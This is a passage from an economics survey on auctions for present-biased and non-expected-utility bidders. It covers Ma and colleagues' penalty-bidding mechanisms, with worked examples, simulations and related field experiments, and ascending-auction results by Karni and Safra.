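| 4 | Yes | 4.0 |
| 14 | Yes | 2.0 |
| 24 | Yes | 0 |
| 29 | Yes | −1.0 |

If the penalty z is below 2, she always stays away and pays it. If z is 2 or more, her expected gain is 0.8 × (16 − 10) − 0.2z = 4.8 − 0.2z, which reaches zero at z = 24. These are long-run payoffs, and β again cancels on Monday.

At a penalty of 2 her gain jumps by 6.4, because she now goes four times in five, and each time she gains 6 from the class and avoids paying 2. The penalty acts as a commitment device for her, but one that is too low only charges her for missing class without getting her to go. A lower penalty can therefore leave her worse off, because her Friday self doesn't carry out the plan that would prevent this.

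As a result, there is no bid that suits every rival. Suppose the highest rival bid is either 1 or 4.

| Her bid | Rival bids 1 | Rival bids 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 24 | −1 | 4.0 |

She should win against a rival bid of 4 and lose against a rival bid of 1, but any bid that beats 4 also beats 1, so she has no dominant strategy. Ma and colleagues give the general form of this argument. With present bias, her gain from winning crosses zero twice as the rival bid rises, from below at 2 and from above at 24, whereas a dominant strategy requires a single crossing from above.

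She therefore has to guess the rival's bid. If she thinks he will bid 1 with probability q and 4 otherwise, a bid of 24 gives her 4(1 − q) − q = 4 − 5q on average, so she should bid 24 if q is below 0.8 and stay out if it is higher. A higher rival bid can also help her, which never happens to the winner in Vickrey's auction. The same winning bid earns her 5 more when the rival bids 4 than when he bids 1.

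The mechanism can still produce a good result without a dominant strategy. The other person in the class example breaks even at a penalty of 4, so he bids 4. If person 1 takes the risk of bidding 24, she wins, attends whenever she can and produces an expected value of 4.8. The second-price auction gave him the place, for an expected value of 2.

The date of the penalty matters too. If the gym adds the penalty to next month's bill, Friday's self multiplies it by 0.5 as well. She then compares −2 with −0.5z, so it takes a penalty of 4 instead of 2 to get her to the class. If a rival bid sets the penalty at 3, she goes to the class when the gym collects on the day, but skips it and pays 3 when the gym bills her later.

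Some sophisticated people still have a dominant strategy. Suppose person 1 could attend only one time in five. She would break even at a penalty of 0.2 × 6/0.8 = 1.5, which is too small to make her go. No penalty would then leave her better off, so her dominant strategy would be to bid zero. People lose their dominant strategy when they need a penalty to attend and would gain from one that works.

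### A naive bidder with a best bid that can hurt her

If person 1 is naive, she expects to go whenever she can, as she did in the second-price auction, and she expects this at any penalty. Her expected gain is therefore 4.8 − 0.2z, which reaches zero at 24, so bidding 24 is her dominant strategy by her own forecast. On Friday she behaves the same way as the sophisticated person.

| Highest rival bid | Gain she expects | Gain she gets |
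|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | −1 |
| 1.9 | 4.42 | −1.9 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 14 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Against a rival bid of 1, she wins, stays at home and pays the penalty. Against a rival bid of 4, she gets what she expected, because the penalty happens to be large enough to make her go, although she thinks she would go without it. A more biased person needs a higher rival bid to make her go. With β = 0.2, she would go only if the penalty were at least 6.8, so against a rival bid of 4 she would stay at home and pay 4.

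Ma and colleagues construct a case, for a later version of the auction, in which a naive winner never uses the place, and the same bids give the same result here. She faces an effort of 5 for a benefit of 7.5, can attend four times in five and has β = 0.2. She bids 10. Her unbiased rival can attend only one time in six and bids 3. She wins and faces a penalty of 3, but it would take 3.5 to make her go, so she pays and the place stays empty. In a second-price auction, he would have outbid her by 2.5 to 2 and used the place whenever he could attend.

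The sophisticated bidder correctly forecasts that small penalties will hurt her and larger ones will help her, so she has no dominant strategy. The naive bidder has one only because her forecast is wrong. If we calculate her gains from what she will actually do, they match the sophisticated bidder's, and 24 is no longer her best bid against a rival bid of 1.

Between the two cases, the answer depends on the perceived bias β̃. Person 1 thinks she needs a penalty of 10 − 16β̃ to get herself to the class. This penalty is zero at β̃ = 10/16 = 0.625, the same value at which she begins to bid in the second-price auction. In that auction, a person below the cut-off still had the dominant strategy of bidding zero.

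| Perceived bias β̃ | Penalty she thinks she needs | Dominant bid | Penalties at which she wrongly expects to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 2 | None | None |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | None | 1.2 to just under 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | None | 0.4 to just under 2 |
| 0.65 | None | 24 | 0 to just under 2 |
| 1 (naive) | None | 24 | 0 to just under 2 |

At 0.6 she knows enough about her present bias that she has no dominant strategy, but not enough to avoid winning the place when the rival bids 1. In that case she expects to gain 4.6 but loses 1.

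### When the effort varies

The example makes the effort exactly 10 every time, and the failure depends heavily on this. Consider a small increase in the penalty for a sophisticated person with later benefit w. It costs her something whenever she stays away. It also sends her to the class on a few more days, those on which the effort is just above what she would have put up with before, and on each of these she is better off by (1 − β)w. Her gain from winning rises with the penalty only if

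(density of effort at the point where she is undecided) × (1 − β)w > probability that she stays away.

For the person whose effort is spread evenly from 0 to 20, with a benefit of 8 and β = 0.5, the left side is 1/20 × 4 = 0.2. This is less than 0.8, the probability that she stays away with no penalty, so her gain falls as the penalty rises. By Ma and colleagues' formulas, she has a dominant strategy of bidding about 2.20. If she were naive, she would bid about 3.06 and lose on average whenever the penalty fell between the two. Ma and colleagues find the same pattern when effort follows an exponential distribution, in which small efforts are common and large ones increasingly rare.

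If person 1's effort varied only between 9 and 11, she would still have no dominant strategy. At a penalty of 1 she would never go and would lose 1, and at a penalty of 4 she would always go when she could and would gain 4.0. The auction is therefore most likely to fail where the effort is nearly the same each time, as with a fixed journey to a gym. It is an open question how common such cases are. Ma and colleagues propose field studies of exercise classes and events to separate the effects of uncertainty and present bias on attendance.

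### Evidence from people who choose their own penalties

A penalty that is slightly too small also causes trouble when there are no rivals. *Futile Attempts at Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2009) models a person who can pay to impose a penalty on herself for consuming something harmful, as a gambler does by joining casinos' exclusion lists. She buys the smallest penalty that she thinks will stop her. If she underestimates her bias at all, the penalty is too small, so she pays for it and consumes anyway. As she learns more about her bias, she buys a larger penalty that still fails, so her welfare falls until her belief is exactly right, at which point it jumps up.

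The result depends on the choice being yes-or-no. If she could consume a little less, even a weak penalty would help somewhat, just as letting effort vary restores the dominant strategy in the penalty auction. Unlike a penalty she chooses herself, the auction can help a person who underestimates her bias, because her rivals set the penalty and it may exceed what she would have chosen. Person 1 with β̃ = 0.55 would choose a penalty of 1.2 for herself and stay at home, but if a rival bids 4, she goes.

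*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) reports a field experiment on self-chosen penalties with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. A bank offered a randomly chosen half of them a savings account with fixed regular deposits and a penalty for default. Each client set her own penalty, which went to charity. Of those offered the account, 27 percent opened one. The offer raised average savings in the bank by 429 pesos, about three days' wages, but 55 percent of those who opened an account defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, around a day's wage.

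More than half of the defaults came immediately after the client opened the account, and most clients either stopped at once or completed the whole plan. Bad luck could explain some defaults, but John thinks that many clients had chosen penalties too weak to overcome their self-control problems. To test this, she built a measure of sophistication from people's inconsistent choices over time and the temptation they reported. People who scored higher opened the account less often, and those who did open one chose larger penalties and defaulted less. The measure is indirect, and these correlations do not establish cause.

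## Letting winners raise their own penalty: a mechanism that restores the dominant strategy

In the one-bid penalty auction, a sophisticated person may win a place and then face a penalty too small to make her show up. Ma and colleagues fixed this in 2020 with the two-bid penalty-bidding mechanism, which lets each winner raise her own penalty. They proved that every participant has a dominant strategy, however biased she is and however well she knows it. The strategy is dominant given her own forecast of how she will behave, so a naive winner can still lose money.

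### How the two bids work

1. On Monday, each person makes an opening bid, the highest minimum penalty she would accept for not using a place on Friday.
2. The organiser gives the places to the highest bidders and announces the highest losing bid.
3. Each winner then chooses her own penalty, which can't be lower than the announced bid.
4. On Friday, each winner learns how much effort going would take and decides whether to go. She pays her penalty only if she stays away.

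Losers pay nothing, and neither do winners who turn up. The organiser only ever receives money, so he cannot run at a loss.

The chosen penalty needs a lower limit. If a winner could choose any penalty she liked, a high opening bid would cost her nothing, and everyone would bid as high as possible. The winner also has to choose before the day of the class. Person 1 from the class example faces an effort of 10 for a later benefit of 16, can attend four times in five and has β = 0.5. If the gym asked her to choose her penalty on Friday, when she would rather stay at home, she would pick the lowest one allowed. On any earlier day β cancels, so she would choose the same penalty as on Monday.

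When a class has several places, winners can end up with different penalties. Suppose the gym has two places, and a third person who bids 1 competes with person 1 and person 2. If person 1 is sophisticated, she chooses a penalty of 2, the smallest that will get her to go. Person 2 goes whenever he can even without a penalty, so he keeps the minimum of 1.

### Why a larger penalty can be worth more to the bidder

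Let w be the later benefit of the class and c the effort on Friday. The effort is uncertain on Monday, and we can treat it as infinite on days when she can't go at all. Facing a penalty z, she expects her Friday self to go if β̃w − c is at least −z, which means that c is at most z + β̃w. Her subjective expected utility is therefore

ũ(z) = the average of (w − c) when c ≤ z + β̃w, and of −z otherwise.

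The whole benefit w appears in the payoff, but only β̃w appears in the condition for going. Monday's self weighs Friday's effort and the later benefit equally, and she expects Friday's self not to. Ma and colleagues rearrange the formula to separate the two views:

ũ(z) = E[max(β̃w − c, −z)] + (1 − β̃)w × P(c ≤ z + β̃w).

The first term is the value of the place to Friday's self, as the bidder imagines her. It never rises with the penalty, because a higher penalty never makes Friday's self better off. The second term adds, for each time she goes to the class, the part of the benefit that Friday's self ignores. It never falls as the penalty rises, because she goes at least as often when the penalty is higher.

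For the sophisticated person 1, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 lowers the first term from −1 to −2. It raises the second term from 0 to 6.4, because she now goes four times in five and each visit brings her 8 that her Friday self would have ignored. Her expected gain rises from −1 to 4.4.

When effort varies widely, a higher penalty may not help even a sophisticated person. For the person with a benefit of 8 whose effort is spread evenly from 0 to 20, the first term falls faster than the second rises. A higher penalty also doesn't help anyone with β̃ = 1, whether unbiased or naive, because her second term is always zero.

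### Why the opening bid is dominant

A winner doesn't have to accept the minimum penalty z, since she can choose anything from z upwards. The value of winning to her is therefore the best she can do within that range:

Ũ(z) = the highest value of ũ(z′) for any z′ of at least z.

| Penalty z | Expected gain ũ(z) if she must accept exactly z | Expected gain Ũ(z) if z is the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
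| 1 | −1 | 4.4 |
| 1.9 | −1.9 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 14 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The middle column, again for the sophisticated person 1, goes from negative to positive at 2 and back to negative at 24, so she has no dominant strategy in the one-bid auction. The last column starts positive and changes sign only once. Ma and colleagues show that this holds for everyone who meets their assumptions, in four steps.

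- Ũ never rises. Raising the minimum only takes options away from her, and the best of a smaller set of options can't be better than the best of a larger one.
- Ũ has no jumps. As the penalty rises, the first term of ũ changes gradually and the second can only jump upwards. Ũ already counts the better penalty on the far side of an upward jump, so it stays level until the minimum passes that point.
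- Ũ starts at zero or above. With no penalty, she expects to go only when β̃w is at least c. The full benefit w is then at least c too, so she never expects to lose.
- Ũ ends below zero. As the penalty grows without limit, her expected gain approaches at most what she would get if she had to go every time, and Ma and colleagues assume that this is negative.

So there is a highest minimum penalty z⁰ that she would accept. If the highest losing bid is r, winning is worth Ũ(r) to her, which is at least zero when r ≤ z⁰ and negative when r > z⁰. With an opening bid of z⁰, she therefore wins whenever she wants to win and loses whenever she wants to lose, as she would by bidding truthfully in Vickrey's auction.

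Choosing the penalty after winning is even easier. The winner faces exactly the penalty she names and the other bidders can no longer affect her, so she names the one she thinks is best for her.

These steps don't use β, and they require only that β̃ be between 0 and 1, whether or not it is correct. The result therefore holds for every level of bias and sophistication. The organiser also doesn't need to know anyone's bias, or how people's efforts and benefits vary.

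Ma and colleagues mention that an organiser could replace the two rounds with one, in which each person would report her later benefit, her possible efforts and her perceived bias. The organiser would then work out who wins and the best penalty for each winner. Ma and colleagues also extend the mechanism to places that differ, such as classes at different hours. The organiser first uses each person's Ũ to find the lowest minimum penalties at which no two people want the same place, and each winner can then raise her own penalty.

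### What the assumptions rule out

The proof relies on three assumptions about V = w − c, the value of going before any penalty.

| Assumption | What it means | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The average of V, counting negative values as zero, is above zero | Going is sometimes worthwhile | Someone for whom the class is never worth the effort |
| The same average is finite | The right to choose whether to go has a limited value | Someone who would pay any price for a place |
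| The average of V is below zero | Having to go every time would be a bad deal | Someone who would accept any penalty |

The third assumption, which the one-bid auction also needs, has the most practical effect. Suppose a person's effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and her later benefit is 12. Going every time would gain her 2 on average. As Ma and colleagues remark, she would accept a penalty of a billion dollars, so she has no highest acceptable penalty to bid. If illness or a call from work sometimes prevents her from going, she will sometimes have to pay, and the assumption holds.

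None of these assumptions concerns β or β̃. They limit what the class can be worth to people but allow any degree of bias.

### The class example again

When both people are sophisticated, person 1 opens with 24 and person 2, who can attend only half the time, opens with 4. Person 1 wins and has to choose a penalty of at least 4. She chooses 4, since raising the penalty above 2 only adds to what she pays on days when she can't come.

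| | Second-price auction | Two-bid mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Person 2 | Person 1 |
| Chance that someone uses the place | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected value of that use | 2 | 4.8 |

The two-bid mechanism gives person 1 both the place and the penalty she needs, without her having to guess her rival's bid. In the one-bid auction, she could get the same result only by gambling on that bid.

The option to raise the penalty matters when the rival's bid is low. If the rival bids 1, the sophisticated person 1 raises her penalty to 2 and gains 4.4. A naive person 1 also bids 24 and wins, but she expects to go whatever the penalty, so she keeps the minimum of 1, stays at home and loses 1.

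The naive person does as well as in the one-bid auction, where she attends the class only if a rival bids 2 or more. Ma and colleagues stress that she still does better than with commitment devices that people must choose for themselves. A naive person would turn down a penalty offered on its own, but she accepts one that comes with a place she wants because she doesn't expect to pay it often.

A partially naive person can do worse than a fully naive one. She knows she needs a penalty, so she raises hers, but not far enough. The results for person 1 with a rival bid of 1 are as follows.

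| Perceived bias β̃ | Penalty she chooses | Gain she expects | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 1 | 4.6 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4.6 | −1 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 4.56 | −1.2 |
| 0.51 | 1.84 | 4.43 | −1.84 |
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

At 0.51, her belief about herself is almost correct, but she loses the most, as in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model of people who buy their own penalties.

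An organiser could protect such people by setting a floor of, say, 2 on the minimum penalty. The floor would work like one more rival bid, so everyone would keep their dominant strategy. But the organiser would have to guess what floor is high enough for biased people without driving others away, which the bidding was meant to avoid.

### What a naive winner gains and what the class gains

When effort varies, even a small penalty brings people to the class more often, but a naive winner may be no better off than in a second-price auction. Suppose two identical naive people compete for one place. For each, the effort of attending is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, the later benefit is 8, and β = 0.5. The winner pays her rival's bid, either outright or as a penalty.

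| | Second-price auction | Two-bid mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Both bid | 1.60 | 3.06 |
| Chance that the winner goes | 20% | 35% |
| Expected value of her going, before payments | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| Average payment to the organiser | 1.60 | 1.98 |
| Winner's average gain | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The penalty nearly doubles the use of the place and raises the value of that use to just below its maximum of 1.60. But the organiser collects the whole increase in value, and the winner loses 0.40 under either mechanism. If both people were sophisticated, competition would leave the winner with an average gain of zero under either one.

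Ma and colleagues measure welfare as the value people get from using the places, without counting payments. This is a standard choice, because a payment moves money from one person to another without destroying it. But a rise in this measure doesn't show that the winners are better off.

Naive bidders are also more likely to win. Ma and colleagues prove that the opening bid, like the bid in a second-price auction, never falls as β̃ rises. If a sophisticated bidder with the same effort, benefit and β competed against one of these naive bidders, she would bid 2.20 and lose. The naive winner would face a penalty of 2.20, at which her true average gain is zero.

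### Simulated auctions

Ma and colleagues compared the mechanisms in computer simulations with five places and 2 to 30 people. In their main model, each person's effort follows an exponential distribution. They drew each person's average effort at random between 0 and 20, and her later benefit between zero and that average, so the third assumption always holds. In the biased populations, they drew β uniformly between 0 and 1. They averaged the results for each setting over 100,000 random groups.

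They used three kinds of benchmark. The first is an ordinary auction in which the five winners each pay the sixth-highest bid, which gives the highest possible welfare when nobody is biased. The second is a first-come, first-served system with a fixed no-show penalty of 0, 2.5 or 5, like the booking rules of many gyms. The third is the best result an organiser could achieve if he knew everything about everyone but couldn't run at a loss or make anyone expect to lose by taking part.

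| Population | Welfare compared with the ordinary auction | Use compared with the ordinary auction |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Higher | Much higher |
| Sophisticated | Higher | Higher |
| Unbiased | Slightly lower | Higher |

The results for partially naive people lie between those for naive and sophisticated people. When few people compete, the ordinary auction, the two-bid mechanism and the booking system without a penalty give naive people similar results, since nearly everyone gets a place and pays nothing. The advantage of the two-bid mechanism grows as places become scarce and the minimum penalty rises.

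Unbiased people do slightly worse because they already make the right decision on Friday, and a penalty makes some of them attend the class when the effort exceeds the benefit. In naive populations, the penalty mostly stops people from skipping the class when the benefit exceeds the effort.

Each fixed penalty performed well only at some group sizes. A small penalty worked when few people wanted places but was too weak when many did. A penalty of 5, equal to the average later benefit, beat the ordinary auction in large groups, but in small groups it deterred people and left places empty. In the two-bid mechanism, the minimum penalty rises automatically with demand.

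In the simulations of 30 people with evenly spaced values of β, the most biased people gained most from switching to the two-bid mechanism. When everyone was naive, the least biased lost a little, for the same reason that unbiased people do. When everyone was sophisticated, the most biased got almost no welfare under the ordinary auction but a substantial amount under the two-bid mechanism. They still bid less than the others and got fewer places.

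In another set of simulations, all 30 people had β = 0.5 and differed only in how well they knew it. Everyone did better than under the ordinary auction. Those who knew their bias better bid lower, so they used the places less and got less value from them. After subtracting the penalties, though, they came out slightly ahead of the more naive.

These simulations provide little evidence about the effect of the second bid. Ma and colleagues show in an appendix that in the exponential model, the expected gain always falls as the penalty rises, however biased the person is. Every winner therefore chooses the minimum penalty, and the one-bid auction would have produced the same results. The same is true of a second set of simulations, in which effort is spread evenly over a range. The gains in both sets come from bidding on penalties instead of prices.

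Only a third set, in which each person's effort is fixed but she may be unable to come, gives winners a reason to raise their penalties. Ma and colleagues drew the later benefit between 0 and 10, the effort between 0 and the benefit, and the chance of being able to come between 0 and 1. They report similar trends. In this population, half of the sophisticated people would never come unless they faced a penalty. The option to raise the penalty should matter most to them when there are no more people than places, because competition then leaves the minimum at zero. Their benchmarks leave out the one-bid auction, which would be hard to add because some of these people have no dominant strategy in it and the theory doesn't predict what they would bid.

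The populations are also invented. They spread β evenly between 0 and 1, so the average person halves the value of every later benefit. Ma and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how large the bias is in practice.

### Where the mechanism falls short

Ma and colleagues had proved that, for unbiased people, the one-bid auction gets the most use out of a place of any mechanism in a large class. They have no such result for biased people, partly because a naive person's bid doesn't depend on her true β. The naive winner who needs a penalty of 3.5 and faces one of 3 could raise it on the spot, but she sees no need to, so the place stays empty.

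The second-price auction can also get more use out of a place when both people know themselves perfectly. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the first person has β = 0.2, can come 50% of the time, and must put in an effort of 10 for a benefit of 20. The second is unbiased, can come 60% of the time, and must put in an effort of 5 for a benefit of 10.

| | First person's bid | Second person's bid | Winner | Use | Welfare |
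|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 0 | 3 | Second | 0.6 | 3 |
| Two-bid mechanism | 10 | 7.5 | First | 0.5 | 5 |

The first person needs a penalty of 6 to make her go, and the rival's bid sets a higher one. She comes less often than the second person would, but gains twice as much as the second person when she does. An organiser who cares only about filling the room would prefer the second-price auction here, while one who cares about total value would prefer the two-bid mechanism.

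Another shortfall is that a winner chooses the penalty that is best for her after payments, which may not be the one that leads to the best decisions. In the exponential model, Ma and colleagues calculate that the penalty that maximizes welfare is (1 − β)w, the part of the later benefit that a biased person ignores. It makes her Friday self go exactly when the full benefit exceeds the effort. For the person with a benefit of 8, an effort between 0 and 20 and β = 0.5, the same rule gives a penalty of 4. Before penalties, the expected value of her place would rise from 1.2 to 1.6. But she would stay away 60 percent of the time and pay 2.4 on average, so accepting this penalty would leave her with an expected loss of 0.8. Even if she is sophisticated, she won't bid a penalty above 2.20.

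Ma and colleagues point out that an organiser could persuade people to accept an effective penalty by paying them in advance, and that he need not run a deficit. Suppose person 1 could attend only one time in five and would need a penalty of 2 to get her to the class. On average she would gain 1.2 from going but pay 1.6 in penalties, so she opens with a bid of zero. If the organiser paid her 0.4 in advance, she would be willing to take part and he would still keep 1.2. The two-bid mechanism doesn't do this, because it pays nobody.

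The mechanism also assumes that bidders have no other costs or benefits on the day they bid. Some conference organisers break this assumption by taking a deposit and returning it to those who attend. For an unbiased person, a deposit paid on Monday and returned on Friday is the same as a penalty. For the sophisticated person 1, it is much worse, because on Monday she pays in full but counts the refund at half its value. A deposit of z is worth −z + 0.5 × 0.8 × (6 + z) = 2.4 − 0.6z to her if it gets her to the class, so the highest deposit she would accept is 4, compared with a penalty of 24. She would still have a dominant strategy, since her gain still crosses zero only once when she can raise the deposit. But her bid would now depend on her true β, and an organiser who used deposits would lose some of the biased people whom the penalty was meant to help.

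The model has only one decision after the bidding. Many real bookings have more, for example when people can cancel on Wednesday and someone on a waiting list can take the place. Ma and colleagues leave this to future work, along with cases in which people arrive at different times or learn about their week gradually.

### Evidence since 2020

The mechanism has remained largely theoretical. Ma (2023), a CV dated July, lists a working paper, *Incentivizing Reliability Through Penalty-bidding Mechanisms*, that combines three earlier conference papers on the subject, but it lists no field trial of the mechanism.

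The closest field evidence is discouraging, since many savers in John's experiment in the Philippines seem to have chosen penalties that were too small. Those savers had no rivals to push their penalties up. In a two-bid auction with strong competition, some of them would have faced larger penalties, and the simulations suggest that this helps most where bias is strongest. With weak competition, their penalties would again have depended on their own choices.

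*Overcoming Time Inconsistency with a Matched Bet* (Woerner, 2021) proposes a related mechanism in which participants bet on their own behaviour. It is strictly budget-balanced, so whatever some participants lose goes to others. The paper shows in theory that offering the bet reduces procrastination among both sophisticated and naive people, and in a field experiment it significantly raised gym attendance. The experiment didn't involve competition for scarce places, which is the problem the two-bid mechanism was designed to solve, but it supports the idea that a mechanism can help naive people too. Returning the money to participants also removes one of the costs that penalties impose.

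A field trial of the two-bid mechanism would need to measure β̃ as well as β, because attendance figures alone can't show whether winners ended up better or worse off than they had expected. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) develops a way to estimate both perceived and actual self-control problems and applies it in a field experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. With such estimates, an organiser could check whether people who raise their penalties raise them far enough.

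## Ascending auctions in which the bidder decides again at every price

In an ascending auction, the price starts low and rises, and each bidder decides at every price whether to stay in. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. Vickrey called this format "logically isomorphic" to the sealed-bid second-price auction, and Li notes that he argued for the sealed bid by reasoning about the ascending auction. A bidder who values the prize at 40 should stay in while the price is below 40 and then leave. If she gives the auctioneer that price in advance, she has made a sealed bid.

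Sealed-bid and ascending auctions are equivalent only if the bidder would leave the ascending auction at the price she would submit as a sealed bid. A present-biased bidder may not, because a new self decides at each price and may disagree with the earlier self's plan.

Subjects in the 1987 experiment by Kagel and colleagues bid as theory predicts in ascending auctions but not in sealed-bid ones. Changing preferences cannot explain this, because the prize had a known cash value. A simpler explanation is that ascending auctions require less planning ahead.

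### Certain prizes and lottery tickets

If a prize is certain to be worth 40, bidding 40 is best for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever her attitude to risk.

Many prizes have a less certain value. A used car may break down, and the winner of a place in an exercise class may be ill on the day. Such a prize is a lottery, and winning it can turn out well or badly at almost any price. The bidder then has to weigh the prize's risk together with the risk of losing the auction.

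The standard theory of such choices is expected utility, in which a person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. This implies the independence axiom. If two gambles share a part, such as a 50 percent chance of the same prize, that part does not affect which gamble she prefers. Earlier sections relied on this axiom whenever a person might be unable to attend a class.

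Karni and Safra (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency, Revelations in Auctions and the Structure of Preferences*, studied bidders who may violate the axiom. Each bidder knows her own value for the prize, meaning the price at which she is indifferent between having it and not having it. They proved that each of the following holds exactly when the bidder maximises expected utility:

- She carries out her own plan in an ascending auction.
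- Her best bids in the two formats are equal.
- She bids her value in the sealed-bid auction.

### A bidder who changes her plan

A constructed example shows how all three can fail at once. The prize is a ticket that pays 100 with probability ½ and otherwise nothing. The bidder hates disappointment, so she values a gamble at the amount c for which the expected gain above c equals three times the expected shortfall below it. For the ticket, ½ × (100 − c) = 3 × ½ × c, so c is 25. Buying the ticket at price p is therefore worth 25 − p to her.

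She has one rival. Half the time he stays away and she gets the ticket free. Otherwise he bids 28.

| Her sealed bid | Worth if the rival stays away | Worth if the rival bids 28 | Worth before she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 25 | −3 | 11 |

A bid of 25 does at least as well as a bid of 30 in each case, but before she knows which case she is in, she prefers to bid 30. If she bids 25, she ends up with 100 one time in four and otherwise nothing, which is worth 10 to her. If she bids 30, she is equally likely to end up with 100, 72, 0 or −28, which is worth 11. An expected-utility bidder would average the two cases and choose 25.

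Before the auction, she hopes for a free ticket, so getting nothing would disappoint her, and she is willing to gamble to avoid that. If the auction is ascending and the rival turns up, she loses that hope. She now compares paying 28 for the ticket with paying and getting nothing, and she prefers to leave at 25. Her plan had allowed for the rival's arrival, so she has learned nothing that should change it.

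Against any known rival bid, 25 is still her best bid. Vickrey compares bids against one rival bid at a time, and a bidder needs independence to conclude that the same bid is best when she doesn't know the rival's bid. Without independence, she has to think about what the rivals are likely to do.

Her sealed bid also depends on the reserve price, the minimum the seller accepts. Suppose she pays the reserve if the rival stays away.

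| Reserve price | Highest rival bid she wants to beat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 28 |
| 20 | 26 |
| 25 | 25 |

Neilson (1994), in *2nd Price Auctions Without Expected Utility*, found a similar pattern more generally. Bidders who maximize expected utility bid the same for a risky prize whatever the reserve price or the number of rivals. If bidders do not maximize expected utility and their attitudes to risk meet two conditions, they bid less as the reserve price or the number of rivals rises, and they bid more in a sealed-bid auction than in an ascending one.

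The problem also affects experiments that ask people what a gamble is worth to them. Karni and Safra (1987) proved in *"Preference Reversal" and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods* that one common design can elicit the true answer only from people who weigh probabilities linearly, as expected utility requires.

### Should a lost chance still count?

The bidder leaves at 25 because she ignores the free ticket she might have had, though one could argue that she should not ignore it. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe the economist Mark Machina's view that risks a person has already borne continue to shape her preferences. A bidder of this kind would still feel the loss of the free ticket when the price reached 28 and would stay in as planned, so no reversal would occur.

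Karni and Safra instead assume that she applies the same ranking of gambles afresh at each price. This assumption fits backward induction, which ignores how a player reached a late stage. Dekel and colleagues show that Machina's approach conflicts with backward induction. They also report that different assumptions have led economists to conclusions ranging from consistency placing no restriction on preferences to consistency requiring expected utility.

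Some evidence that people do reconsider comes from Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. Nakajima (2011), in *First-price auctions, Dutch auctions, and buy-it-now prices with Allais paradox bidders*, describes a bidder who prefers a 40 percent chance of winning at $400 to a 50 percent chance at $500, but prefers winning at $500 for certain to an 80 percent chance of winning at $400. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays her own bid, she bids $400. In a Dutch auction she also plans to wait for $400, but when the price reaches $500 she can have the prize for certain, so she takes it.

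If many bidders are like her, Dutch auctions should raise more money than sealed bids. They raised less in early laboratory experiments, where the price fell by about 0.75 to 2 percent of its starting level every second. They did better in later experiments, where the price fell by 5 percent every five minutes or once a day. Nakajima suggests that bidders in a fast auction may have no time to reconsider and so follow their original plan. That could explain why the advantage disappears, but not why the early Dutch auctions raised less than sealed bids. Bidders may also accept a high price in a slow auction because waiting is a nuisance. Nakajima proposes raising the stakes to distinguish this explanation from reconsideration, because a fixed nuisance should matter less for an expensive prize.

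### One player at every price

In *Ascending Bid Auctions with Behaviorally Consistent Bidders*, Karni and Safra (1988) adapt Strotz's consistent planning to auctions. The auctioneer announces rising prices, and a separate player represents the bidder at each price. These players rank gambles the same way, but each considers only what can still happen from her price onwards. A "behaviorally consistent" bidder never chooses a plan that she knows she will abandon.

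At each price, all remaining bidders say at the same time whether they are in or out, and nobody who leaves can return. If one bidder remains, she pays the current price. If all the remaining bidders leave together, nobody gets the prize.

Karni and Safra acknowledge that real auctions don't use this last rule, but it simplifies the analysis by ensuring that a player who leaves gets nothing. If the auctioneer broke ties by chance, leaving would be a gamble with odds that depended on how many others were still in. Karni and Safra argue that the rule is a good approximation when small price steps and widely varying preferences make ties rare.

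Karni and Safra's main result concerns bidders whose preferences satisfy betweenness: if a bidder prefers one gamble to another, she ranks any random mixture of the two between them. Expected utility implies betweenness, but some other preferences also satisfy it, including those of the bidder who hates disappointment. Karni and Safra prove that the player representing such a bidder at each price should stay in if the price is below her value and leave once it reaches her value.

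The proof starts with prices at or above her value. A player who stays in may win now, win later at a higher price or lose, and winning at any of these prices is no better for her than losing. By betweenness, a mixture of these outcomes is also no better than losing, so she should leave whatever the rivals and her own later players do.

At a price below her value, the player knows, by the first step of the argument, that her later players will leave once the price reaches her value. If she stays in, she will either win at a price below her value, which is better than losing, or lose. By betweenness, any mixture of these outcomes is at least as good as losing, so she should stay, whatever her rivals do.

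Suppose the disappointment-averse bidder faces a price of 20, and her rival is equally likely to leave now or to stay until the price is far above 25. If she stays, she has a one-in-four chance of gaining 80 and a one-in-four chance of losing 20, and otherwise she gains and loses nothing. This is worth 2 to her, so she stays. At a price of 30, with the same chances of the rival leaving, staying would be worth about −3.3, so she would leave.

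The second step relies on the first, because staying at 20 would be worth −15 to her if her later selves stayed in until 60 and the rival left either now or at 60. The definition of a dominant strategy for a biased bidder holds her later conduct fixed at her own forecast, and here the proof supplies that forecast.

When every bidder satisfies betweenness, the bidder who values the prize most wins. But a bidder's choices during the auction can still differ from her original plan. In the example with the rival who bids 28, the bidder would pay up to 1 before the auction to be held to her plan, because following it is worth 11 to her and what she would otherwise do is worth 10.

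### Bidders who prefer to toss a coin

Betweenness means that a mixture of two gambles is never worse than the worse of the two (quasi-concavity) and never better than the better one (quasi-convexity). Karni and Safra (1989) prove that a bidder's best leaving price in an ascending auction equals her value if and only if her preferences satisfy betweenness.

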